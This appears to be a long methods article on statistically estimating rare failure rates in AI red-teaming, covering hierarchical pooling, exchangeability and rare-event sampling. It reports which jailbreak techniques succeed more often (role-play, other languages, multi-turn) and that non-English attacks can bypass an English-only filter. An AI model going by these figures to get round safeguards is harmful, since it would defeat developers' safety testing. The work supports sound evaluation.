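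For log-odds models, the hyperprior goes on σ, the standard deviation of the categories' log-odds. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends a uniform prior on σ, or a half-t prior when there are few groups. A half-t is the positive half of a Student t distribution, so it favours small values but allows large ones. Gelman advises against inverse-gamma priors on the variance, which are popular because they simplify computation, and shows by example that they can cause serious problems while appearing uninformative. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread than inverse-gamma priors in most settings, although inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

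A uniform prior on the standard deviation generally works well with more than five groups, according to a rule of thumb in *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture cure modelling framework to utilize multiple survival datasets* (2024), a study of melanoma survival. The invented table has six groups, but the rule does not account for how much information each group provides, and a category with 25 attempts at a 2% failure rate provides very little. The problem is worse with two groups. *Design and analysis of umbrella trials*, a review of medical trials that test several treatments at once, suggests that estimating the spread may then be impractical and that experts could set the amount of borrowing directly.

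Analysts who want a single value of σ can at least keep it from being zero. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), describes gamma-family priors that do this while letting the estimate come as close to zero as the data support. For full Bayes, the post favours the positive half of a standard normal distribution. Either choice avoids accidentally concluding that all categories have the same failure rate, but with counts this sparse, the prior largely determines how different the categories' rates appear.

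For this reason, a red team should report its estimates for several values of M or several hyperpriors. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* similarly recommends that applicants whose drug trials borrow information between groups of patients show how the results change with the strength of borrowing. In the invented example, the estimate for prompt injection stays at or below 2% throughout, so a rule that flags any category estimated above 3% would never flag it. The same rule would flag multi-turn attacks at M = 100 but not at M = 1,000. More multi-turn attempts would do more to settle whether that category's rate is above 3% than a more elaborate hyperprior would.

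### A published framework and its example priors

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a hierarchical framework for AI test results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework as suitable for small samples, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The framework's main model has the log-odds form described earlier, with nested populations of subdomains within domains and domains within AI models.

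The first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). Its overall estimate is midway between the two, whereas the plain average over all questions is closer to the reasoning score because there are more reasoning questions.

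A second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two benchmarks and finds the same differences as ordinary t-tests. The third covers 11,650 attempts by four AI models at 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that can use tools. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one, because the AI models often passed or failed every attempt at a task. Broadwater's safety prompts showed the same pattern.

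These examples are weak evidence of how the models perform on sparse data. Luettgau and colleagues report that their intervals are wider than the standard errors from conventional analysis, but they are comparing 95% intervals with bars of one standard error on each side. Ordinary 95% intervals for the first example would run from about 44% to 50% and from 83% to 85%, almost identical to the hierarchical ones. With over a thousand answers per domain, partial pooling has hardly any effect.

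(One version of *HiBayES* uses the word "shrinkage" for this widening of intervals. Another uses it in the ordinary sense.)

The priors in the examples suit benchmark accuracy, which is often near 50%. The common log-odds has a Normal(0, 1) prior, which puts 95% of its probability on success rates between 12% and 88%. A 2% failure rate has log-odds of −3.9, almost four standard deviations below the mean. In the first example, an extra term widens the prior slightly, so 2% is about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean.

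This prior still raises the estimate after 500 attempts. With ten failures under complete pooling, the most probable log-odds corresponds to a failure rate of 2.7%, compared with the observed 2.0%. If the team had made only the 25 prompt injection attempts, with no failures, the estimate would be 9%.

The prior on the spread causes the opposite problem. For most levels of the hierarchy, the standard deviation σ has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, although a few have scales between 0.5 and 1. At a 2% failure rate, a σ of 0.1 means that the true rates differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. This gives the prior the weight of roughly 5,000 attempts, so the multi-turn estimate would fall nearly all the way to the mean. At a 50% success rate, the same σ would give it the weight of about 400 attempts.

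The coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 on the log-odds scale, far more than would be expected if σ were 0.1. Thousands of answers were enough data to override the prior, but ten failures would not be.

The beta-binomial model for GAIA has the opposite problem. The prior on its equivalent of M has a mean of 10 and makes values above 100 almost impossible. Applied to the invented categories with the mean failure rate held at 2%, this prior gives estimates of about 5.4% for multi-turn and 0.9% for prompt injection. The example priors in a single paper span nearly the whole range from separate estimation to complete pooling.

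As a safeguard, Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors before fitting the model and checks whether the simulated data are plausible. A red team that expected failure rates near 2% would see simulated rates mostly between 12% and 88% and know to change the prior.

Some red-team data would pass this check. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe-response rates under attack ranged from 14.8% for child sexual exploitation to 22.7% for intellectual property. On the log-odds scale, those rates lie within two standard deviations of the Normal(0, 1) mean and span only about 0.5. Without jailbreaks, rates for the same hazards ranged from 1.6% to 20.3%, a log-odds span of 2.8. A prior on the spread that suits models under attack can therefore be much too narrow for the same hazards without jailbreaks.

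The closest published analysis to a pooled red-team table, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), uses wider priors. It tested four AI models with 363 attack scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Nine raters per language judged the responses, giving 52,272 ratings. A rater counted an attack as successful if they judged the response at all harmful. Observed success rates ranged from 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.2% for Pixtral Large. Compared with English, role-play attacks worked less well in Spanish and attacks with openly harmful images worked better.

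Their hierarchical model partially pools prompts and raters but not attack techniques. Each technique's effect has its own Normal(0, 2) prior, whose spread is fixed in advance instead of learned from the other techniques. With the same prior on the common rate, a 2% failure rate is about two standard deviations from the prior mean, and ten failures in 500 attempts would give an estimate of 2.2%. For the spreads that the model learns, the prior has a mean of 1, about twelve times that of the half-normal prior in *HiBayES*. With a σ of 1 and a 2% failure rate, pooling adds only as much information as a few dozen attempts.

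### What a clean run is worth

A better prior does not add to the evidence from the attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run without failures can support a claim of safety. Kaur compares an unacceptable failure rate of 0.1% with an acceptable rate of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For no failures in 520 attempts, the size of the widely used harmful-prompt set AdvBench, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77.

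A ratio of 1 would favor neither rate. After a clean run, someone who began with even odds on the two rates would put the chance of the higher one at 43%. One failure in 520 attempts would instead give a ratio of 1.54 and a chance of 61%, so at these rates a single failure is more informative than a clean run.

At higher rates the order reverses. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 attempts without a failure give a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which cuts the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. For the invented prompt injection row, 25 attempts without a failure give a ratio of 0.60 between rates of 4% and 2%.

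The number of clean attempts needed to reduce the odds by a given factor is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Kaur uses this to derive a floor. With at most 100,000 independent attempts, a clean run can at least halve the odds that the rate is twice as high as claimed only for rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, even 100,000 clean attempts would barely change those odds. A clean run still gives an upper bound on the rate, which is 0.57% for 520 attempts.

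The bound assumes independent attempts. If prompts come in families of ten that share a template, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1.9. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Kaur also warns against counting every message in an adaptive attack as a separate trial. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each depending on the last reply, has run one trial. That trial can still provide strong evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11 for unsafe versus safe. A laboratory would have to measure those two rates on reference models before using this argument.

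Pooling adds evidence from other categories, but that evidence is relevant to a given category only if they share a population. The category's own attempts still provide only limited evidence.

For prompt injection, as the pooled estimates showed, most of the reassurance came from the assumed population rather than from the 25 clean attempts.

The same applies to very rare failures. If six categories each had 100,000 clean attempts and exactly the same failure rate, the combined 600,000 attempts would lower Kaur's floor to about 2.3 in a million. If the categories differ, the floor for each lies somewhere between Kaur's original figure and this lower one, and its exact position cannot be determined from clean runs alone. *From mechanism to phenotype*, which discusses trials of one treatment in several diseases, similarly notes that Bayesian methods can stabilise estimates from small samples,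 but that the results then depend strongly on how well the prior fits the situation.

### Measuring rare rates directly

A developer with access to the model itself can also make failures more common in a controlled way and correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why this is useful in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five AI models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request.

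Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it unsafe, sample responses from this unsafe version, and weight each response by how probable it is under the original model compared with the unsafe one. Suppose that 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that each is 2,000 times less probable under the original. The estimated failure rate is then 100/500 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, directly sampling 500 responses would find no failures 95% of the time. In their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling to produce matching estimates.

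The correction works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of failure as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the altered model seldom produces a failure that matters under the original, most batches miss that failure and give an estimate that is too low, while the occasional batch that contains it gives it a very large weight. Methods that search for rare triggering inputs, instead of rare responses to a given input, can fail in a similar way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that they often find no trigger for the rarest targets and return an estimate of zero.

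In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than an altered one. They use the model's internal activations to judge which partly written responses seem more likely to end in a failure, and periodically shift the sampling effort to those.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method for making failures common enough to count. Safety fine-tuning changes the probability of each possible next token, or piece of text. ALE reverses that change and continues past the original model's probabilities. It uses unlabelled responses to measure how far the token probabilities have moved and choose a suitable degree of amplification, so a judge has to label only one batch.

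For each failure in that batch, the token probabilities show how quickly the response becomes less likely as the amplification decreases. Averaging this decline over all the failures gives the slope of the log failure rate. ALE follows a straight line with that slope back to the model of interest. In one example, 124 of 1,024 amplified responses compared two secret codes insecurely, and those failures provided both the amplified rate and the slope.

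Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three for 37 of them. On short pieces of code, where each failure takes a single form, importance sampling had a typical error factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but needed about four times as many labels. On longer code, the failures took several forms. For one target, none of the failing programs in the direct sample appeared among the amplified ones, and importance sampling gave less than 2% of the true rate, while ALE overestimated it by 31%. Some of ALE's other estimates were far off, including one at 12% of the direct count and another at five times the count.

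ALE requires the model's full token probabilities from both before and after safety training, which outside testers of a commercial chatbot rarely have. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on only one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short code completions. All the methods that sample responses measure how often a particular prompt leads to a failure, but a red team wants to know how often a whole category of attacks succeeds. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. An accurate rate for one prompt injection attack would therefore leave the rate for the whole category uncertain. Estimating the category's rate from a handful of attacks would again require a model of how the attacks differ.

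## When categories and prompts can be treated as exchangeable

A red team needs a reason to treat attacks as members of one population before using results from some to estimate the failure rate of others. The usual reason is exchangeability, the judgement that relabelling the units would not change one's beliefs about them. The units can be categories or prompts within a category, and the judgement can be right for one and wrong for the other.

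### The definition and de Finetti's theorem

Before testing, a red team has some joint probability distribution, p(θ₁, θ₂, …, θ₆), for the failure rates of its six categories. The rates are exchangeable if this distribution stays the same under every reordering of the labels, so that, for example, p(θ₁, θ₂, …, θ₆) = p(θ₂, θ₁, …, θ₆). The distribution describes what the team knows, not how the AI model works, so two teams with different knowledge can correctly reach different conclusions about whether the same categories are exchangeable.

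The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s what follows from this judgement. If a sequence is exchangeable however far it continues, one's beliefs about it have the same form as if each item were an independent draw from a single population with an unknown distribution. For attempts that either fail or do not, the probability of a particular sequence with k failures in n attempts is:

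P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dF(θ)

Here θ is a common failure rate and F is a prior distribution for it. A hierarchical model applies the theorem at two levels. If attempts within a category are exchangeable, we can model them as sharing a failure rate, and if the categories are exchangeable, we can model their rates as draws from a common population. The theorem does not determine the shape of that population, so the Beta distribution is a further assumption.

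Exchangeable rates are usually dependent, because each one provides information about the unknown population. If a team instead treated the six rates as independent, it could learn nothing about prompt injection from role-play results and would have to estimate each rate separately. Exchangeable rates do become independent when the population is known. With Beta(2, 98) fixed in advance, the estimate for prompt injection would be 1.6% whatever happened in the other categories.

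Exchangeable rates also don't have to be similar. The ten pumps' failure rates differed by a factor of 40, yet someone who knew nothing about the individual pumps could still treat them as exchangeable. Conversely, rates of 2.0% and 2.1% are not exchangeable for someone who knows which category has the higher rate. Medical writing often merges the two ideas. For example, *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) describes exchangeability partly as an assumption that groups of patients may respond alike. In the Beta-binomial model, the prior strength M, not exchangeability, determines how similar the rates are expected to be.

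### Exchangeability given covariates

Teams usually know something that distinguishes their categories, such as whether the developer's filter covers each one. A recorded property of a unit, like this one, is called a covariate. Failure rates may be exchangeable among categories with the same covariates even if they are not exchangeable overall.

In the log-odds model, the analyst writes log(θ/(1 − θ)) = μ + βx + u, where x is 1 for categories outside the filter and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β is the average difference between the two groups, and only the leftover deviations, u, have to be exchangeable. The disk-drive model likewise shrank each drive type's estimate toward a value predicted from its manufacturer and capacity. It had 99 drive types, enough to support several covariates, but with six categories even one covariate leaves very few in each group.

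### The argument for pooling, premise by premise

Categories can be treated as exchangeable if, before testing, the team knows nothing that would separate their failure rates apart from the covariates in the model. To an experienced tester, though, the names alone are informative, since published attacks give reasons to expect multi-turn persuasion to work better than a simple encoding. A team that expects a large difference should put it in the model, but omitting a slight hunch does little harm.

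It must also be possible to extend the list of categories, because de Finetti's theorem concerns sequences that can grow without limit. A taxonomy is finite and may not meet this condition. Suppose a team knows that one of six categories has a 10% failure rate and the other five have 1%, but doesn't know which category has the higher rate. The rates are exchangeable, and each has an expected value of 2.5%. If the team then learns that multi-turn is the category with the 10% rate, the expected rate for the other five falls to 1%. A hierarchical model that learned its mean from the data would instead raise its estimates for those five.

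The model must also assume a shape for the population of failure rates. A single Beta distribution cannot represent one cluster of rates near 1% and another near 20%, a pattern that could arise when a filter blocks some techniques but not others.

The counts have to be fair evidence about the rates. They are not if many attempts are near-copies of one prompt, or if testers choose attacks based on what has already worked.

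Finally, the argument assumes that the team wants good estimates across all categories. A developer deciding on a release may care mainly about the worst category, and an attacker needs only one category where attacks succeed.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the developer's filter works only on English, so attacks in other languages bypass it. With Beta(2, 98), pooling puts the failure rate for other languages at 1.4%, with 95% of the probability below 3.4%. Much of the evidence for that low estimate comes from categories that the filter protects. A covariate for filter coverage would not correct this, because only one category lies outside the filter and the data cannot separate the effect of the missing filter from other differences between that category and the rest. The team has to rely on the 40 attempts and a separate prior. Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and the weight of ten attempts,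 gives an estimate of 2.0%, with 95% of the probability below 5.9%.

Two categories can also share one weakness. Multi-turn and long-context attacks, for example, might both work because safety training has less effect in long inputs. Each category may look like any other on its own, but their rates rise and fall together. Exchangeability then fails, because swapping the labels "long context" and "role-play" would change which pair is linked. If the two rates were identical, the team could combine the counts into 6 failures in 185 attempts and estimate 2.8% for both, instead of 3.75% for multi-turn and 1.8% for long context. A less drastic solution is to add a level to the hierarchy, so that the rates of related categories shrink toward a family rate and the family rates shrink toward the common rate.

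The choice of taxonomy can change the results. Suppose the team splits multi-turn into five narrower categories of 12 attempts each, without changing any transcripts. The team estimates the population mean as a weighted average of the observed proportions, with weight n/(n + M) for each category. At M = 20, the split raises the mean from 2.1% to 3.0% because multi-turn, which has a high failure rate, now gets more total weight. The estimate for prompt injection also rises, from 0.9% to 1.3%. Splitting role-play instead would lower the mean to 1.9%. At M = 100, splitting multi-turn has a smaller effect, raising the mean from 2.1% to 2.4%. Complete pooling gives 10/500 under any taxonomy.

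The choice of taxonomy affects how much weight each kind of attack gets in the pooled estimate. Giarrusso and colleagues sort attacks into seven families, while Ford and colleagues use six techniques with different boundaries. Adding a family level to the model reduces this effect, because five subtypes of one family then carry little more weight than the family would as a single category. A team should still fix its categories before it sees the counts, and check whether a plausible alternative taxonomy changes any decision.

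### Does shrinkage hide the worst category?

With a Beta(2, 98) prior, the multi-turn estimate falls from 6.7% to 3.75%. If the developer delays release whenever any category's estimate exceeds 5%, pooling would allow this version to be released. The James-Stein guarantee gives little reassurance about the multi-turn estimate, because it covers only the total error across categories.

One option is to give the population distribution heavier tails, as Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh did for unusual pumps. Shrinkage depends on how steeply the logarithm of the population density falls away from the mean. For normally distributed log-odds with standard deviation σ, the pull toward the mean on a category at distance d is d/σ², which keeps growing with distance. For a Student t distribution with scale σ and ν degrees of freedom, the pull is (ν + 1)d/(νσ² + d²). It is strongest at d = σ√ν and then falls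 toward zero, so extreme categories stay closer to their own observed rates.

Another reply comes from basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases that share a genetic mutation. Each disease is a "basket", often with only a dozen patients. *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2015) proposed the exchangeable/non-exchangeable model, or EXNEX. Each basket belongs to the common population with some prior probability and otherwise has its own prior. The data then update that probability. The two replies are closely related, since *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) points out that adding a weakly informative component to a prior makes it heavy-tailed.

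Bayes' rule updates the weights on the two components. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, write it as posterior odds = prior odds × the ratio of the probabilities of the data under the two components. Suppose the prior weights are equal, the common population is Beta(2, 98) and the separate prior is Beta(1, 9). Four failures in 60 attempts have a probability of 3.9% under the common population and 7.8% under the separate prior, so the separate component's weight becomes 7.8/(7.8 + 3.9), or 0.67. The estimated failure rate is 5/70, or 7.1%, under the separate prior and 6/160, or 3.75%, under the common population. The weighted average is 6.0%.

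| Jailbreak category | Failures / attempts | Pooled estimate | Weight on separate prior | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3/200 | 1.7% | 0.22 | 1.7% |
| Encoded text | 1/50 | 2.0% | 0.31 | 2.4% |
| Other languages | 0/40 | 1.4% | 0.27 | 1.6% |
| Multi-turn | 4/60 | 3.75% | 0.67 | 6.0% |
| Prompt injection | 0/25 | 1.6% | 0.29 | 2.0% |
| Long context | 2/125 | 1.8% | 0.24 | 1.9% |

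The multi-turn estimate now exceeds the developer's limit, and the probability that the multi-turn rate is above 5% rises from 19% to 56%. The other estimates change little. A full analysis would also estimate the common population from the counts.

A developer with a failure-rate limit for every category should also calculate the probability that at least one category exceeds its limit. The highest pooled estimate tends to understate the highest true rate, because any of several categories might be the worst. In the invented example, the probability that some category is above 5% rises from 22% to 63% when the prior changes from ordinary pooling to the mixture.

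### What the mixture costs

The mixture borrows less even where borrowing was appropriate. For prompt injection, the 95% point of the posterior rises from 3.8% to 5.4%. *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, a post on Gelman's blog, reports more generally that a mixture prior never has a larger effective sample size than its least informative component. By that result, the prior in the example has an effective sample size of at most ten attempts, the size for Beta(1, 9), compared with 100 for Beta(2, 98).

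Daniells and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulated trials with five baskets. On average, 15% of patients responded in baskets where the drug did not work and 45% in baskets where it did. They set each method's threshold to give each basket a 10% false-positive rate when the drug worked in none of them. When the drug worked in only one basket, which had 13 patients, the false-positive rate in the other four rose to 16.9% with the plain hierarchical model and 11.8% with EXNEX, because both models pulled the other baskets' estimates toward that of the successful one.

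They also simulated the situation from the worst-category objection, in which the only unusual basket is also the smallest. When the drug worked in just one basket of seven patients, the plain hierarchical model detected the effect 63.7% of the time, compared with 69–70% for every other method, including separate analysis. The loss was modest, and EXNEX avoided most of it.

A further simulation drew the true rates at random, so several baskets often had high rates at once. Effective baskets passed the threshold 87.5% of the time with the plain model, 86.0% with EXNEX and 81.5% with separate analysis. EXNEX kept most of the benefit of pooling, and its false-positive rate was 3.2%, versus 5.0% for the plain model.

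The weights are hard to choose. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) suggests a prior weight of 0.5 for every basket because trial designers seldom know enough to justify another value. It adds that putting a prior on the weight makes no difference, since only that prior's mean affects the result. Daniells and colleagues found that fixed weights of 0.5 respond too little to the data. Their modified version sets each basket's weight by how closely its results resemble the others'. Its strictest form kept false positives near 10%, but had about two percentage points less power than EXNEX when the true rates varied at random.

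Widening the separate prior can also make the model borrow too much. Beta(1, 1) assumes less about the rate than Beta(1, 9), but it spreads its probability evenly over rates up to 100%, so it gives less probability to 4 failures in 60. Switching from Beta(1, 9) to Beta(1, 1) lowers the posterior weight on the separate component from 0.67 to 0.30 and the multi-turn estimate from 6.0% to 5.0%. Ratta and colleagues show the extreme form of this effect, known as Lindley's paradox. With an almost infinitely wide separate component, their model kept borrowing in full however badly the old and new data disagreed. They recommend choosing the width and the prior weight together. In the red-team example, Beta(1, 1) would need a prior weight of about 0.83 to reach the same posterior weight as Beta(1, 9).

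*Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) notes that EXNEX can have several exchangeable groups, but that the weights and priors then need careful thought. Several groups would suit a filter that covers only some categories. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) adds a middle option for dose-toxicity curves, in which a basket can share information about the slope while keeping a separate prior for the starting level. Ten failures would be too few to choose between these refinements.

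### Prompts inside a category

The binomial model treats the attempts within a category as exchangeable. That may be reasonable for 25 unrelated prompts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same idea. Some pairs of prompts are then more closely linked than others, as with categories that share a weakness.

In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cluster prompts with similar embeddings. The number of clusters is unknown, so they give it a prior centred at about half the number of prompts. They assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same chance of success, and each cluster's chance has its own Beta(1, 1) prior.

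Llewellyn and colleagues use prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, to illustrate the problem. The prompts try to make a model invent JavaScript packages that do not exist, and their embeddings fall into distinct groups. The prompts for several other attacks are related in a similar way. Counting such prompts as independent overstates the evidence. If the 25 prompt injection attempts were five groups of near-copies, they could be worth as few as five independent attempts, which would raise the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures from 11% to 45%.

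The clustering model is hierarchical, but instead of partial pooling it uses complete pooling within clusters and none between them. Both choices are a problem for rare failures. Prompts with similar meanings may have very different failure rates, as Angell and colleagues' results on rewording showed. And with a uniform prior for each cluster, a cluster with one attempt and no failure gets an estimate of 33%. Averaging 25 such clusters, each with a single prompt, would still give 33%. Repeated runs of each prompt, which Llewellyn and colleagues recommend, reduce this bias. Learning a Beta prior from all the clusters, which treats the clusters as the exchangeable units, would reduce it further.

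Ford and colleagues partially pool the prompts after accounting for technique, language, type of harm and other covariates, so the prompts need to be exchangeable only given those covariates. The standard deviation of the prompt effects was 1.74 in log-odds, so a prompt one standard deviation above average had 5.7 times the average prompt's odds of success. That is almost as large as the 7.1-fold gap between the most and least effective of the main techniques. A category's observed rate can therefore depend heavily on which prompts the testers happened to write.

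### Whether a technique has the same effect everywhere

A red team with several models or languages could save data by assuming that each technique multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor everywhere. Interaction terms test this assumption by letting the factor vary. Ford and colleagues included interactions between technique and language, which give these odds ratios relative to attacks that add noise or distractions:

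| Technique | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Response priming | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Strategic framing | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Refusal suppression | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Adding noise | 1 | 1 |
| Ignore instructions | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The order is almost the same in both languages, but the effects differ in size. In Spanish, role-play loses more than half of its advantage over adding noise. The estimate of that change is fairly precise (ratio 0.45, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.56) because the testers used the same prompts in both languages, so the differences between prompts largely cancel. The order is less certain, since the English odds ratio for role-play could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.0.

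The ranking of the AI models changed more. In English, attacks succeeded against Pixtral Large 50.5% of the time and against Qwen Omni 31.2%. In Spanish, the figures were 32.0% and 35.6%. No single adjustment for language could reproduce this reversal. Part of the change might come from the raters, since each language had its own panel, but a panel that was simply more lenient would have shifted all the models in the same direction.

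Ford and colleagues' analysis has no interaction between technique and AI model. It therefore assumes that, within each language, role-play multiplies the odds by the same factor for Claude as for Pixtral, and it cannot test that assumption. A red team that pools categories across models should add an interaction term and estimate its spread from the data. If the spread is near zero, each technique has about the same effect on the odds for every model, but if it is large, results from one model are a poor guide to which techniques will work on another. The same applies to successive versions of one model.

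### Predictive checks

An analyst can check a fitted model against data in two main ways. In a posterior predictive check, they simulate new tables from the fitted model and compare a feature of them, such as the number of empty rows, with the same feature of the real table. In cross-validation, they fit the model to part of the data and score its predictions for the rest.

With six categories, the number of rows without failures is a weak test of whether the categories share one failure rate. The invented exercise would produce 1.8 such rows on average if every category had a 2% failure rate, and 2.3 if the rates were drawn from Beta(2, 98). The table has two, which fits either model. The multi-turn row is a slightly better test, because the probability of four or more failures is 7% with Beta(2, 98) and 3% with one shared rate.

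Cross-validation that leaves out single attempts tests predictions for categories the team has already tried. Leaving out a whole category instead tests how well the population distribution predicts a new one, but six categories allow only six such tests.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used cross-validation to choose a model for similarly sparse results. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of them with a language model's help. After seeing how few succeeded, they fitted four Bayesian models to all five tasks. The models differed in whether they partially pooled the tasks or kept them separate, and in whether they allowed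 for differences in participants' skill.

| Model | Tasks partially pooled | Tasks separate |
|---|---|---|
| With participant skill | −309.0 | −310.8 |
| Without participant skill | −362.7 | −364.9 |

The scores estimate the total log probability that each model assigns to results left out of the fit, so higher is better. Allowing for skill improved the score by more than 50 points, while pooling the tasks improved it by about 2. Each score has a standard error of about 16. The standard error of the difference between two scores is smaller, because the same results are easy or hard to predict with both models, but 2 points is still weak evidence for pooling.

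Hong and colleagues chose the model with pooled tasks and participant skill. It estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The other models gave broadly similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. A red team could likewise find that two models score almost equally in cross-validation but give different estimates for the category the team most needs to judge.

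## How physicists correct a population for what they could not detect

Pooling can mislead if some results are more likely than others to enter the data. Astronomers always face this problem, because bright objects are easier to detect than faint ones. Their hierarchical model has the same structure as the red team's. Each source, such as a star or a pair of colliding black holes, has its own properties, which instruments measure with noise. The aim is to learn about the population the sources come from. Astronomers then add a selection function, which gives the probability that a source with given properties enters the catalogue.

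### Ninety bright sources and ten faint ones

Suppose a survey detects 90 bright sources and 10 faint ones. If the telescope picks up 90% of bright sources and 10% of faint ones, there were about 90/0.9 = 100 bright sources and 10/0.1 = 100 faint ones. Half the population is bright, although bright sources make up 90% of the catalogue. The estimated faint total is less certain because each faint detection represents ten sources, so three more or fewer faint detections would change that total by 30.

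This division works because the survey can distinguish bright sources from faint ones. Suppose instead that the instrument gives only high, medium or low readings, and the survey lists only sources that read high or medium.

| True type | High reading | Medium reading | Low reading (not listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Faint | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The detection chances are still 90% for bright sources and 10% for faint ones. On average, 100 bright and 100 faint sources produce 70 high readings and 30 medium ones. Twenty of the medium readings come from bright sources and ten from faint ones, but the astronomers cannot tell which are which. Essick and Fishbach (2023), in *DAGnabbit! Ensuring Consistency between Noise and Detection in Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, show that fitting the detected sources first and then dividing by the detection probability generally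 gives biased results. This method is safe only if measurement is perfect or every source is equally detectable. Otherwise the correction has to be part of the likelihood.

### The likelihood with selection

Mandel, Farr and Gair derive this likelihood step by step in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases* (2019). They credit Loredo's *Accounting for Source Uncertainties in Analyses of Astronomical Survey Data* (2004) with the first correct published solution that they know of. In this section, θ stands for the properties of a source, such as its mass or brightness, and Λ for the hyperparameters of the population.

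If the survey measured every source perfectly, the probability density of finding one with properties θ would be the population density, p(θ | Λ). A survey that misses some sources draws only from the detectable part of the population, so the density has to be divided by the size of that part:

A(Λ) = ∫ p_det(θ) p(θ | Λ) dθ

Here p_det(θ) is the selection function, and A(Λ) is the share of the whole population that the survey would detect.

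With noise, the survey records data d instead of θ. The search lists a source if its data pass a threshold, so p_det(θ) is the chance that a source with properties θ produces data above the threshold. The true properties are unknown, so the model averages over them. For a catalogue of independent sources, the likelihood is a product with one factor per source:

p(data | Λ) = ∏ [ ∫ p(d | θ) p(θ | Λ) dθ / A(Λ) ]

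Dividing by the detection probability makes the probabilities of all the data that could have entered the catalogue add up to one. In the example, let f be the share of sources that are bright. The detection probability A is then 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f). A listed source has a high reading with probability 0.7f/A and a medium reading with probability (0.2f + 0.1(1 − f))/A. At f = 0.5 these probabilities are 70% and 30%, which match the catalogue exactly, so the best estimate is that half the sources are bright. The evidence is only moderate, since the 100 readings are about five times as probable at f = 0.5 as at f = 1, where every source is bright.

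Mandel and colleagues also derive the same result a second way, by modeling all the sources, including the missed ones, and then summing over everything the missed ones could have been. This version also estimates the total number of sources, N, because the expected number of detections is N × A. In the example, 100 detections and an A of 0.5 imply 200 sources. They tested it on a simulated survey that listed 24 objects and missed 80, and it recovered both the brightness distribution and the expected total.

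### The common mistake

Many analysts also multiply by p_det(θ) inside the integral for each listed source, which accounts for the source's detection twice. The source had to be detected to appear in the catalogue, but its data are already known, and data above the threshold always lead to a detection, whatever kind of source produced them.

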